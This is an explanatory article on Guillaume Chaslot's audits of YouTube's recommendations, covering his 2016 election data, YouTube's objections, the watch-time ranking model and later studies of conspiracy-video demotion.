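# Guillaume Chaslot's investigation of YouTube recommendations and conspiracy videos

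## Who is Guillaume Chaslot, and how did his program record YouTube's recommendations?

Guillaume Chaslot is a French computer programmer who worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011 and later became one of their best-known critics. In 2016 he wrote a program that searched YouTube for a term, followed the videos the site suggested, and recorded them. During that year's US presidential election, the record leaned heavily towards videos that favoured Donald Trump, many of them conspiratorial. In February 2018 the Guardian, a British newspaper, published an analysis of the record, and YouTube disputed the findings. Researchers have since spent years studying whether the site draws people towards extreme views.

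YouTube's suggestions come from a recommender system, software that predicts which items a user will choose and ranks them accordingly. The suggestions appear on the homepage and in the "up next" list, the column of videos beside the one playing. With autoplay on, the first video in that column starts when the current one ends. Chaslot's program recorded the up next list as a visitor with no viewing history would see it, a kind of test called a cold-start audit.

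An audit of this kind gives evidence about what YouTube recommends by default. It is much weaker evidence that chains of recommendations grow more extreme, and it cannot show how real viewers reach extreme videos or whether watching them changes what viewers believe. People arguing about Chaslot's data have often failed to distinguish these four claims.

### Chaslot at YouTube and Google

Chaslot has a doctorate in artificial intelligence and had worked at Microsoft and Google, according to *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University. He wrote in a WIRED essay, *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, that one of his main tasks at YouTube was to increase the time people spent on the site, and that this goal seemed harmless to him at the time.

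He also wanted the site to show people a wider range of material. MIT Technology Review (2018) describes a prototype he built in 2011, which drew on a user's Google searches. Someone who looked up "Ford Focus" would see results about that car at the top of the page, then cars in general, then things they had searched for before, such as ice skating. The company shut down his project to diversify recommendations, according to *An enigmatic algorithm* (2019), a website about the YouTube system.

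Chaslot moved to display advertising at Google, and his employment ended in 2013. Katzowitz wrote in the Daily Dot article *Did YouTube's recommended videos swing the election for Trump?* that Google fired him "apparently over his performance issues". Chaslot says the company fired him because he kept pushing to change how recommendations worked and to give users more control over them. When MIT Technology Review put his version to Google and YouTube, neither addressed it. Both accounts may be true, since a manager can see an engineer who keeps returning to an unwanted project as a poor performer.

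It is also a little unclear exactly what Chaslot was pushing for. His prototype was meant to make recommendations less narrow and did not specifically address false information, but later profiles focus on disinformation. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that he raised concerns about radicalization and disinformation while still at YouTube. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* reports that he left after failing to convince colleagues that there was a problem. Both accounts rely on his own recollections, given years later.

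Chaslot says he stopped working on YouTube's recommendations in 2011, before the company made its best-known change to them and well before it rebuilt them with deep learning. In 2018, YouTube told MIT Technology Review that the system had "changed substantially" since his time. This is a fair reason for caution about his explanations of why the system behaved as it did, but it does not undermine his records, because his program read YouTube's live pages in 2016.

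### How YouTube chose videos

In its early years YouTube ranked videos by popularity, and its later suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and thumbnails. In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, the minutes viewers spend on videos, and later that year it announced that it was adjusting search the same way. YouTube told uploaders in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that it now favoured videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, including whatever they watched next.

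The company gave several reasons, including that people who watched more were presumably happier with what they found and that longer viewing created more chances to earn revenue for its partners. YouTube recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* that the change immediately cut views by 20%, while the 2012 post reported an immediate rise in the time people spent watching. Fortune (2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company thought the new target rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

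*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) gives a fuller technical description. The three Google engineers split the task of recommending videos into two stages because no model could process millions of videos in detail every time somebody opened a page.

The first stage, candidate generation, cuts those millions to a few hundred. The system learns to represent each video as a list of numbers, so that videos with similar audiences get similar lists. It averages the lists for everything a person has watched, does the same for their searches, adds facts such as location, and feeds the result through a neural network. The network produces a list of numbers for the person, and the system picks the videos whose lists are closest to it.

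The second stage, ranking, puts the few hundred videos in order. Because it handles so few videos, it can use hundreds of details about each one and about the person's past interactions with similar ones. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the engineers' description of the ranking score as "a simple function of expected watch time per impression". An impression is one showing of a video's title and thumbnail, whether or not anyone clicks.

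Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of showings that lead to a click | 10% | 5% |
| Minutes watched per click | 2 | 12 |
| Total minutes from 1,000 showings | 200 | 600 |
| Expected minutes per showing | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Twice as many people choose A as B, so a system that ranked by clicks would put A first. Ranking by expected watch time puts B first, because its expected watch time is three times A's.

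YouTube cannot know these averages in advance for a particular person and video, so the model has to learn them. The engineers used a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds that something will happen, here a click. Ordinary logistic regression counts every past showing equally, but the engineers weighted each clicked showing by the minutes watched and counted each unclicked showing as one. The odds the model learns are then the total minutes watched divided by the number of unclicked showings. For A that is 200 divided by 900, or about 0.22, and for B it is 600 divided by 950, or about 0.63. Both are slightly above the true values of 0.2 and 0.6, and the gap shrinks as clicks become rarer. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) confirms that the learned odds approximate expected watch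 time, and calls the method one of the industry's standard solutions.

They also identify a side effect: a platform that recommends on this basis drifts towards favouring length itself, because long videos tend to collect more minutes and so weigh more heavily in training. Zhan and colleagues found that Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, shifted steadily towards showing longer videos over 11 months. YouTube had told uploaders in 2012 that padding a video would not necessarily help, since bored viewers leave. But if the same drift occurred on YouTube, an hour-long monologue about a secret plot could have ranked higher partly because of its length.

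No part of the calculation measures whether a video is true. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), The Morning Paper's summary of the engineers' work, quotes them as saying that they rarely observed how satisfied viewers were and had to rely on noisy stand-ins. YouTube says that during 2016 it began giving more weight to satisfaction, using signals such as likes, so it is unclear how closely the system Chaslot recorded that autumn matched the published description.

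### The feedback loop

Chaslot hypothesizes that a system like this one ends up promoting falsehoods without anyone intending it. He explained the mechanism in an interview for TNW's *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019). In his account, outlandish videos keep people watching, so the system recommends them more widely, which brings their makers more views and advertising money. The makers, and others who notice their success, then produce more of the same, which gives the system more such videos to recommend. Chaslot has added that when conspiracy theories convince viewers that the rest of the media is lying, those viewers will spend less time with it and more on YouTube.

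Most of this loop follows from what YouTube has published. If a certain kind of video holds people for longer, a ranking by expected watch time will favour it, and uploaders do respond to what earns money. The weakest part is the first claim, that falsehoods hold viewers better than other material does. YouTube denies this, saying it has seen no evidence that borderline content, its name for videos that come close to breaking its rules, is more engaging on average. It also says that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than round-earth ones, and that when it demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Chaslot points instead to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who acknowledged in 2018 that borderline posts there drew more engagement.

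YouTube's figures come from inside the company, and outsiders cannot check them. YouTube chooses candidate videos and ranks them separately for each person, so a video that bores nearly everyone can still score very highly for the few it grips. An average over all viewers would also fail to show this. Chaslot's program could not show it either, because it recorded which videos YouTube recommended and had no access to how long anyone watched them.

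### What the program did

The project's code, *Exploring YouTube recommendations*, is published under the GitHub account pnbt with instructions and an example run. The example uses the search terms "global warming", "vaccines" and "nasa". It is set to start from four search results, follow four recommendations from each video, and go four layers deep.

1. Search YouTube for the term and take the top four results.
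2. Open each result, read its up next list, and note the first four videos there.
3. Open each of those videos and note the first four in its own list, and carry on in this way for four layers.
4. Count how many times each video has turned up.
5. Print the 50 videos with the highest counts.

Four search results lead to 16 recommendations, then 64, 256 and 1,024, for a total of 1,360 recommendations from one search term. Many videos appear more than once, and the program ranks each video by the number of other videos YouTube recommends it beside. An optional setting starts the run from the most viewed videos for a term instead of the top search results.

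Anyone running the code can change these settings, so the example doesn't show how deep the 2016 election runs went. For a later project on the French presidential election, the team behind the program gave its settings in a post that MediaShift (2017) republished. Each day from 27 March 2017, a script searched for each of the 11 candidates by name and followed the top three recommendations six times. If it followed all three at every step, one starting video would yield 1,092 entries. The up next list held about 20 videos, so the script ignored most of the videos a visitor could have clicked. The team also noticed that on some days, half of the most suggested videos for a candidate later disappeared from YouTube, which is a good reason to record recommendations as they appear.

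A plain count gives the third video in a list the same weight as the first, although autoplay only starts the first. It also combines recommendations from every step the program followed, so a list of the 50 most recommended videos does not show whether videos at the sixth step were more extreme than those at the first.

In his early work, Chaslot used search results as a baseline for his counts, comparing the first 20 recommended videos for a query with the results of Google and YouTube searches for the same words. This baseline is useful but limited, because search results are themselves a ranked selection and do not represent everything on the site. The limitation matters for his statement to EU DisinfoLab that YouTube recommended more flat-earth videos than round-earth ones. YouTube says that people upload far more flat-earth videos, so a system that picked videos on the subject at random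 would produce a similar imbalance.

### From one programmer's data to AlgoTransparency

Chaslot gathered his US election data in 2016 and published his own analysis a few weeks after the vote. The AlgoTransparency website began in 2017, while he was working for Bayes Impact, a non-profit that builds open-source software. He led the project with Adrien Montcoudiol, Soline Ledésert, Nicolas Wielonsky, Frédéric Bardolle and Mathieu Grac, as part of a French non-profit called Data For Good. Small grants paid for it, and later a fellowship from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.

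The method changed as the project grew. In 2016 and 2017 the program started from search terms. By 2019 the site was reporting which videos YouTube recommended from the largest number of channels, and it eventually monitored more than 800 channels that carry news and information. Figures from the later site are therefore not a direct continuation of the 2016 series.

### What the method cannot see

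AlgoTransparency acknowledges that YouTube personalizes part of its recommendations, and says that it used an account with no viewing history. The advantage is that a visitor's past habits did not influence what the program found. However, most YouTube users have a history, and candidate generation relies heavily on it. Someone who usually watches cookery videos might never see the conspiracy videos on Chaslot's lists, while YouTube might recommend many more of them to a person who watches them regularly.

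Megan Brown, a New York University researcher who has studied the recommendations real users receive, made the same point in an interview for The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022). She said automated visitors can reveal something about the default settings, but people do not encounter recommendations that way in daily life. Seemingly minor choices, such as whether to log in to an account, can also affect the results. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand studied such choices systematically and concluded that drawing specific inferences from YouTube audits is harder than one might expect. Chaslot also picked the search terms himself, so his results describe those subjects and not YouTube as a whole.

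The other large gap is that the program follows every recommendation it is set to follow, while a person may follow none. Chaslot has openly acknowledged this, and blames YouTube for withholding the figures that would fill the gap. He gave MIT Technology Review the example of a video about the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, which had 2.5 million views. The public view count doesn't show whether YouTube recommended the video 50 million times to get those views, or 500,000 times while people shared it with each other.

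## What did the 2016 data show, and do YouTube's objections hold?

In an analysis published after the election and quoted by The Markup, Chaslot wrote that more than 80% of the videos YouTube recommended were favourable to Trump, whether the program started from a search for "Trump" or "Clinton". He added that a large proportion of the recommendations were divisive and fake news.

The Guardian's journalists later checked Chaslot's database by hand. Katzowitz reports that they could not watch every video, so they took 1,000 of the most recommended and judged whether each was likely to have helped Trump or Hillary Clinton.

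| Judged to favour | Videos | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 643 partisan videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 551 | 55% | 86% |
| Clinton | 92 | 9% | 14% |
| Neither | 357 | 36% | |

Among the partisan videos, six favoured Trump for every one that favoured Clinton. This finding is solid as a description of what the program recorded. Judgements like these are open to dispute, but the gap is too wide for a few doubtful cases to matter. The journalists would have had to misjudge about 230 of the 551 pro-Trump videos for the two sides to be level. Even if all 357 neutral videos had favoured Clinton, Trump would still have led by 551 to 449.

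The journalists sorted the videos by which candidate they favored, not by whether they were true, so an accurate report that damaged Clinton and an invented story about her health would both have counted for Trump. Chaslot said that dozens of the videos featured conspiracy theories, including claims that Clinton had suffered a mental breakdown or had Parkinson's disease, and claims of secret sexual affairs. "Dozens" is imprecise, and the 551 figure is not a count of conspiracy videos.

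Katzowitz also reports that people watched the election videos in the database more than 3 billion times before the vote, and concludes that Trump benefited from "tainted algorithms". The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it includes views that came from searches, subscriptions and links on other sites. YouTube has attributed 70% of viewing to recommendations, but that is an average for the whole site and could be far off for political videos. Some people who clicked on a recommendation would also have found the video without it.

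### Do recommendations simply reflect viewers?

YouTube told the Guardian that its systems reflect what people search for, how many videos are available and what people choose to watch, and that this was not a bias towards any candidate. Juniper Downs, the company's global head of public policy, expanded on this when British MPs questioned her in Washington on 8 February 2018. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), she said that YouTube had seen more searches for one of the candidates, and that broadcasters had also given one candidate more coverage than the other.

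This would explain why YouTube recommended more videos *about* Trump, but the Guardian had counted videos that *favoured* him, many of which were attacks on Clinton. Heavy interest in Trump should also have brought up many videos hostile to him. The number of searches for each name also doesn't explain why recommendations leaned the same way whether the search was for "Clinton" or "Trump".

Downs also told the MPs that YouTube builds no political bias into its algorithms. Chaslot had not accused it of doing so. In 2017 he wrote that the promotion of falsehoods was an unintended consequence of YouTube's algorithm, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems.

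The other two parts of YouTube's reply, supply and viewing choices, are much harder to dismiss. Knowing whether a recommender amplified something requires a baseline, which is the mix of videos people would have seen without the recommender. The table below compares the Guardian's six-to-one ratio with four hypothetical baselines.

| Pro-Trump share of partisan videos without the recommender | Pro-Trump videos for each pro-Clinton one | What recommending six to one does to the imbalance |
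|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Multiplies it by six |
| 75% | 3 | Doubles it |
| 86% | 6 | Leaves it unchanged |
| 92% | 11.5 | Roughly halves it |

If 86% of the partisan videos available on YouTube were pro-Trump, picking among them at random would have produced the Guardian's result. If the true share was higher, the recommender was showing pro-Trump videos less often than random selection would have. The 2016 count doesn't measure the share of available videos that were pro-Trump, so it can't establish whether the recommender favored them.

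It is also unclear which baseline would be fair. Counting uploads gives a video watched by ten people the same weight as one watched by ten million. Counting views avoids this, but recommendations produced many of those views. Ingram (2018) notes in *Spotlight on fake news and disinformation turns toward YouTube* that the system then treats such views as a sign of demand. If that happened in 2016, YouTube partly created the "viewer interest" itself. Megan Brown told The Markup that people debating recommenders often don't ask "compared to what", and that any replacement would also follow some algorithm and might amplify other harmful material.

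YouTube was far better placed than any outsider to estimate the baseline. Christian Matheson, one of the MPs, pointed out that the company held the complete data and suggested that it run Chaslot's method on them. Downs did not take up the suggestion and returned to viewer interest. When Matheson said that recommendations could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, she replied that people leave the service when YouTube inserts videos opposed to what they have shown an interest in. That may well be true, and it is a reason to give people what they already watch, but it doesn't explain how they came to watch it.

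### Objections to the method

YouTube told the Guardian that it strongly disagreed with "the methodology, data and, most importantly, the conclusions". When Matheson asked why, Downs said that YouTube had not received the 8,000 videos in the data set, and that Chaslot was a former employee. Neither point identifies an error. In the same hearing, she accepted that some recommendations from the period were "not where we want to be", and said the company had since made progress in promoting authoritative news sources. She was more direct about a Wall Street Journal investigation published that week, which had found divisive and false videos among YouTube's recommendations. She said the company was not proud of those results.

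Mozilla's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work* (2019) is a timeline of YouTube's replies to outside research. It shows that YouTube used almost the same sentence about methodology, data and conclusions in August 2019, about a study by Swiss and Brazilian researchers, and again in January 2020. Mozilla was not a neutral observer, because Chaslot was one of its fellows at the time, but the timeline quotes the statements directly.

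YouTube gave detailed objections in October 2019, after the news site Quartz used AlgoTransparency's data in a story about a Chinese propaganda video on Hong Kong.

- **Most recommendations are personalized, and AlgoTransparency's are not.** This is correct and applies equally to 2016.
- **AlgoTransparency counts every recommendation as if somebody had watched it.** This is also fair, and it applies to the 2016 counts too.
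- **Its channels do not represent all of YouTube.** This concerns the later version of the project. The 2016 program started from searches for the candidates' names, which is a narrow starting point but a sensible one for a study of election videos.
- **YouTube could not reproduce the results.** This would be serious, but the company published nothing that would let others check it. Recommendations also change constantly, so a later attempt may fail even when the original record was accurate.

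YouTube added that a video by the news outlet Vox about the Hong Kong protests had ten times as many views as the propaganda video, but Quartz's story was about recommendations. The company's two strongest objections make it hard to draw conclusions about what viewers saw or did, though they do not show that the program misread the pages it visited.

### Satisfaction, engagement and the spectrum of views

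Chaslot blamed the lean on the pursuit of watch time. YouTube answered that satisfaction had counted for more since 2016. That disputes his explanation but not his observations, because the list leaned six to one regardless of what the system was optimizing for.

Measuring satisfaction also probably would not have kept conspiracy videos down. In its later account of the system, YouTube says it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings. YouTube concedes in the same account that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming the earth is flat. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports, citing Reuters, that YouTube executives acknowledged in 2017 that a change towards more gratifying videos could help misinformation and hoaxes spread.

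The company has not always been consistent about watch time either. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told The New York Times in March 2019 that watch time was one signal among several, in a passage that Gizmodo reproduces. Three months later, according to Mozilla's timeline, YouTube told Sky News that it no longer used watch time as a metric. In 2021 it listed watch time among the signals it uses.

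Mohan also claimed in that interview that extreme content does not drive "a higher version of engagement or watch time" than other content, as TheWrap reported. He further claimed that recommendations cover a spectrum, with some videos leaning one way and some the other. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) reject both claims in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. On engagement, they cite Zuckerberg's statement about Facebook, which is suggestive but concerns a different company's product.

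Downs had given the MPs better evidence a year earlier. She said that when YouTube began demoting clickbait, meaning videos with sensational titles and thumbnails, watch time fell at first, as the company had expected, but later recovered and then grew. She also conceded that an MP might be right to assume people would watch more clickbait if YouTube offered it.

A system that learns from what people watch this week will register the early loss and go back to promoting clickbait, unless somebody at the company decides to accept that loss. Political extremism is different from clickbait, but the same pattern could apply. Mohan could be right that extreme videos bring YouTube no extra viewing in the long run, even if the system favoured them in 2016 because they held people's attention on the day.

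His claim about a spectrum is true of Chaslot's data but does little to rebut them. An up next list of 20 videos in the Guardian's proportions would contain 11 that favoured Trump, seven that favoured neither candidate and two that favoured Clinton. A viewer could pick any of them, but the list would still be lopsided. Faddoul and his co-authors reply that people prefer videos that match their existing views, so a varied list does not lead to varied viewing. This reply also weakens their own case, because the more viewers' existing views determine what they pick, the less of their viewing can be blamed on the recommender.

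### Flat earth and climate change

Chaslot ran further comparisons in 2017, taking the first 20 recommended videos for each question. When he asked whether the earth is flat or round, about 90% of the videos promoted the flat-earth theory, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems. On climate change, about 70% of the videos called it a hoax, compared with 25% of the first 20 Google results for a question about whether global warming is real.

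YouTube's explanation that people upload far more flat-earth videos is plausible, since few people who accept that the earth is round feel a need to make a video saying so. When reputable sources don't address a question or use a phrase, other sources that do will fill the results. Downs described a similar gap in news coverage. When share prices fell that week, YouTube recognized "stock market plunge" as a news search but not "stock market crash", because established outlets were using the word "plunge".

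But YouTube has said that these videos get far fewer views on average, so their recommendations could be compared with their share of views instead of their share of uploads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are nine flat-earth videos for every round-earth one, and that each round-earth video gets ten times as many views as each flat-earth one. Flat-earth videos would then make up 90% of uploads but only 47% of views. Recommending them 90% of the time would match their share of uploads but be almost double their share of views. YouTube made its statement in 2021, after it had begun demoting such videos, which would have reduced their views. Still, the number of these videos uploaded is not enough to show that YouTube is right.

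The climate result is more informative than the election count because it includes a comparison with Google search, although that is a demanding standard. Richard Gingras, Google's vice-president of news, told the MPs at the same hearing that about 10,000 people around the world rate its search results, partly on whether the sources have appropriate authority, following 160 pages of guidelines. Google also searches the whole web, including newspapers and scientific bodies that may have made few videos. Some of the gap between 70% and 25% therefore comes from what Google's ranking removed and from what was never on YouTube.

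A later study by the activist group Avaaz found much lower figures. Avaaz examined 5,537 videos, according to The Daily Beast's *YouTube Has Been ‘Actively Promoting’ Climate Denialism Videos*. *Bad Recommendations*, a summary of the study, explains that from August to December 2019 the researchers used a YouTube service that lists related videos to identify the 100 recommendations most likely to appear for each search. They judged that 8% of these videos contradicted the scientific consensus for "climate change", 16% for "global warming" and 21% for the more sceptical phrase "climate manipulation". The study and Chaslot's test are more than two years apart and used different methods, so the drop from 70% cannot be attributed to any single cause. The lower figures are still a good reason not to quote the 70% as a general fact about YouTube.

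### Two French elections

If the 2016 lean was not peculiar to that campaign, a similar one should appear in other countries. In the weeks before the 2017 French presidential election, AlgoTransparency collected 1,542 of the most recommended videos from daily searches for the 11 candidates. In the results, which MediaShift republished, three candidates dominated the video titles: Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the far left, Marine Le Pen of the National Front, and François Asselineau, a little-known candidate who wanted France to leave the European Union. Together they accounted for nearly 60% of candidate mentions, compared with the roughly 27% they would have received if mentions had been split equally among the 11. They led even when the search was for another candidate.

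Asselineau's prominence is striking because he was polling below 1%, so general popularity cannot explain it. A small group of supporters could explain it if they uploaded and watched a great many videos, which opinion polls don't measure. The team also counted names in titles, and a video with Le Pen's name in its title may well be an attack on her.

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) studied the next French campaign on a much larger scale. From 17 January to 10 April 2022, they ran over 12,000 sessions with sock puppets, automated browsers that imitate users. In each session, a browser with no viewing history opened a random video in the national news section of YouTube's French site, watched it for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose the next four videos. Across all sessions, the browsers recorded 1.31 million recommendations.

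The researchers then labelled the 1,000 most recommended sources, which accounted for about 90% of all recommendations, and assigned a political orientation to channels run by politicians and others with a clear party affiliation.

| Orientation of the channel | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Far left | 444,116 |
| Left | 480 |
| Centre | 643 |
| Right | 292 |
| Far right | 150,927 |

More than 99% of these recommendations went to the two extremes. The imbalance was present from the first step and grew only slightly as autoplay continued, so the study gives little support to the idea that successive recommendations lead steadily towards the extremes. The type of source did change. Between the first step and the fifth, recommendations of videos from the printed press fell from 24,000 to 8,000, while those from politicians and YouTube's own creators rose from 51,000 to 65,000.

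These last figures point to a problem in the paper. The political channels are a subset of that rising category, which cannot have received much more than 300,000 recommendations over five steps, yet the far-left total alone is 444,116. The researchers' statistical models use smaller samples, with about 88,000 far-left and 15,000 far-right recommendations, compared with a few hundred for each of the groups between them. The imbalance is just as stark in these samples, but the headline totals still need explaining.

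The labels also understate the centre's presence. Only two of the labelled channels were centrist and five were moderate left. An interview with a centrist minister on the television channel TF1 would count as television, not as centrist. A party that relied on broadcasters would therefore barely appear in the data, even though a politician's own busy channel would be counted every time.

Figeac and colleagues say they found a structural bias embedded in YouTube's system, but they acknowledge that their design cannot determine whether the recommendations reflect or amplify the supply of videos on the site. Calling the result a bias therefore goes further than the evidence. Their results do count against reading Chaslot's election data as a sign that YouTube's system has a built-in preference for the right, because in France in 2022 the far left received about three times as many recommendations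 as the far right. The data from both elections fit better with a system that favours whichever political camps use YouTube most effectively, although nobody has shown how much the system adds to the lead those camps already have.

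## What did YouTube change, and did conspiracy recommendations fall?

On 25 January 2019, almost a year after the Guardian's article, YouTube announced its most important change, which was to recommend borderline content less often. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell that year, according to both YouTube's figures and an outside count that Chaslot helped to make. In the outside count, part of the fall soon reversed.

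### From labels to demotion

YouTube first added information alongside videos without changing how it recommended them. On 2 February 2018, the day the Guardian published its analysis, YouTube began placing notices with a link to Wikipedia under videos from news broadcasters that receive government or public money. In March Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, announced that YouTube would combat hoaxes by showing text from Wikipedia and other websites alongside some videos, according to The Star's *YouTube to display Wikipedia blurbs alongside conspiracy videos* (2018). Slate's *YouTube is adding fact check links for videos* reports that links to Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica began appearing that summer, first under videos about climate change.

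In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of videos such as those promoting phony miracle cures, claiming the earth is flat, or making blatantly false claims about events like 9/11. It estimated that the change would affect less than 1% of the content on the site, and it started with a small set of videos in the United States. The videos stayed on YouTube and could still be found by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. The news agency AFP reported in *YouTube demotes flat-earthers, conspiracy theorists* (2019) that YouTube would stop recommending such videos, but the company had promised only to recommend them less.

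YouTube uses human ratings to decide which videos to demote. Outside evaluators follow public guidelines to judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, among other things. Each video they assess gets up to nine opinions, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, and doctors advise on videos about medical treatments. YouTube uses the ratings to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to categorize new ones. The classifier scores the remaining videos on how likely they are to be borderline, and YouTube says it demotes those it classifies as borderline. A second set of ratings measures how authoritative a video is, and for news and information a higher score moves the video up.

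The demotion can override clicks, watch time and survey answers, so a conspiracy video can drop in the recommendations even if it holds viewers for an hour. This was a real change from the ranking score that Google's engineers described in 2016, which did not include accuracy. YouTube does not say how high a video must score to count as borderline or how far it then drops.

According to Hale in *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube’s Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy*, Chaslot called the change a "historic victory" that would save thousands of people from rabbit holes, sequences of recommendations that lead to steadily more extreme videos. "Thousands" was a guess, since nobody outside YouTube knew how many people had followed such a path.

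### How much credit the exposé deserves

AlgoTransparency's *Our impact* page lists "We prompted YouTube to change their algorithm" among the project's achievements. Further down, it credits a large effort by journalists, academics and NGOs, and this wider credit fits the record better.

AlgoTransparency describes the labels of 2 February 2018 as part of an effort against conspiracy and propaganda. But YouTube's *Greater transparency for users around news broadcasters* (2018) mentions neither conspiracy theories nor the Guardian, and presents the labels as continuing its 2017 work on news. The Guardian had been in touch with Google about its article, so the timing may not be a coincidence, but nothing public shows a connection. CJR's *YouTube wants the news audience, but not the responsibility* (2018) notes that the Wikipedia links came after criticism of false claims about the Parkland shooting.

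According to Kelleher's *Up Next* (2019), YouTube made its January 2019 announcement a day after BuzzFeed published a feature on where the site's recommendations lead. The article may have hastened the announcement, but YouTube could hardly have designed the change in a day. The company already had experience with the technique. It says it began keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations in 2011 and demoting tabloid-style ones in 2015. Chaslot's data very probably added to the pressure on YouTube, because newspapers and legislators used them. Only YouTube's internal records could show how much the data mattered.

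### YouTube's figures for 2019

Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), published in June, reported the first result, a drop of over 50% in US views of borderline content and harmful misinformation from recommendations. In December YouTube reported that US watch time of such content from "non-subscribed recommendations", those shown to people not subscribed to the channel, had fallen by an average of 70%. YouTube compared four weeks in September and October with January, and credited the fall to more than 30 changes to its system.

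The June figure counts views and the December figure counts minutes, although the two are often quoted as a single decline. YouTube published neither the totals behind the percentages nor a list of the videos, so nobody outside the company can check them. If YouTube used its own classifier to count conspiracy videos, any that the classifier missed would not have been demoted or counted.

YouTube later said that viewing of borderline content from its recommendations was "significantly below 1%", and that it aimed to keep such views under 0.5% of all views on the site. Tubefilter (2022) reported the figure as the share of borderline videos' own views that came from recommendations, which would be a much stronger claim. On that share, YouTube has said only that most views of borderline videos don't come from recommendations of channels the viewer isn't subscribed to.

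### An outside count

Faddoul and colleagues checked YouTube's claims. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program opened the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 recommendations beside it. The program used US addresses and had no viewing history. The researchers kept the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day, and analysed more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months.

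To find the channels, they started with the 250 most subscribed in English, repeatedly added the one YouTube recommended most often until they had 12,000, and kept those that dealt with news and information. This was a broader starting point than Chaslot's 2016 searches for two candidates' names. But the program followed recommendations only one step from each video, so it did not test whether long chains of recommendations grow more extreme.

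There were too many videos to watch, so the researchers trained a classifier on about 1,100 examples. It uses a video's title, description, tags, transcript and top comments. The wording and tone of the comments account for 64% of the classification, so it depends more on viewers' reactions than on the video's content.

In a test on 340 videos, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial (its precision), and it caught 86% of all the conspiratorial videos in the test (its recall). The researchers chose the test videos so that low, middling and high scores were equally common. In everyday use most videos probably score low, and any conspiracy videos among them would lower the recall. The researchers corrected their estimates for false alarms but not for misses, so they consider the results conservative.

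They calculated the share of conspiratorial recommendations in two ways. The raw share counts all recommendations equally, while the weighted share counts those beside popular videos more heavily. Suppose a video with a million views has one conspiracy video among its 20 recommendations, and a video with 10,000 views has ten among its 20. The raw share is 11 out of 40, or 27.5%. The weighted share is 5.4%, because almost all the views were of the video with only one.

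The raw share peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018 and the weighted share at almost 6%. Both dropped in the spring of 2019, and the raw share briefly fell to 3% in early June. The weighted share reached its lowest point in May and then rose steadily.

| Source | What was counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2019 | US views of borderline content from recommendations | Down over 50% since January |
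| YouTube, December 2019 | US watch time on it from non-subscribed recommendations | Down 70% since January |
| Faddoul and colleagues, raw share | Recommendations beside news and information videos | From almost 10% to a low of 3% |
| Faddoul and colleagues, weighted share | The same, weighted by views of the source video | By early 2020, 40% below its level at the announcement |

Faddoul and colleagues call YouTube's figures mostly consistent with their own and conclude that the company acted on its promise. The weighted share better reflects what people saw, and it fell by much less than 70%. YouTube announced its policy just after what the researchers call a conspiracy boom, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal that would have happened anyway.

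The 10% peak is compatible with YouTube's statement that borderline content makes up a fraction of 1% of what people watch. The researchers counted recommendations beside news and information videos, whether or not anyone clicked them. YouTube's figure covers viewing across the whole site, most of which has nothing to do with news.

#### Which channels and subjects fell

The results for individual channels are the strongest evidence that YouTube acted deliberately. Ten channels, including that of the British conspiracy theorist David Icke, accounted for more than 20% of all conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. A general loss of interest in conspiracy theories would not have affected those ten so much more than the rest.

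Five other channels rose instead, from less than 0.5% to 25%: Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool. The researchers suspect that YouTube had put such channels on an approved list, which let their more dubious videos through. This is plausible for Fox News, which YouTube names among the authoritative sources it has promoted since 2017. But the classifier may also have misjudged some of these videos. It sometimes flags videos that debunk conspiracy theories, and a documentary about ancient Egypt could attract comments about aliens whatever it claims.

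The fall also varied by subject. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations for the three kinds of video that YouTube had named in its announcement, and none for coronavirus conspiracy theories, although YouTube hosted many such videos. YouTube kept recommending videos about religious prophecies, lost civilisations and QAnon, a theory built on anonymous messages about a secret cabal in government. The researchers infer that YouTube could detect most conspiracy theories if it wanted to, and that it decides which ones to demote as a matter of policy. That seems right for subjects with obvious keywords, but less certain for videos that mix fact with invention.

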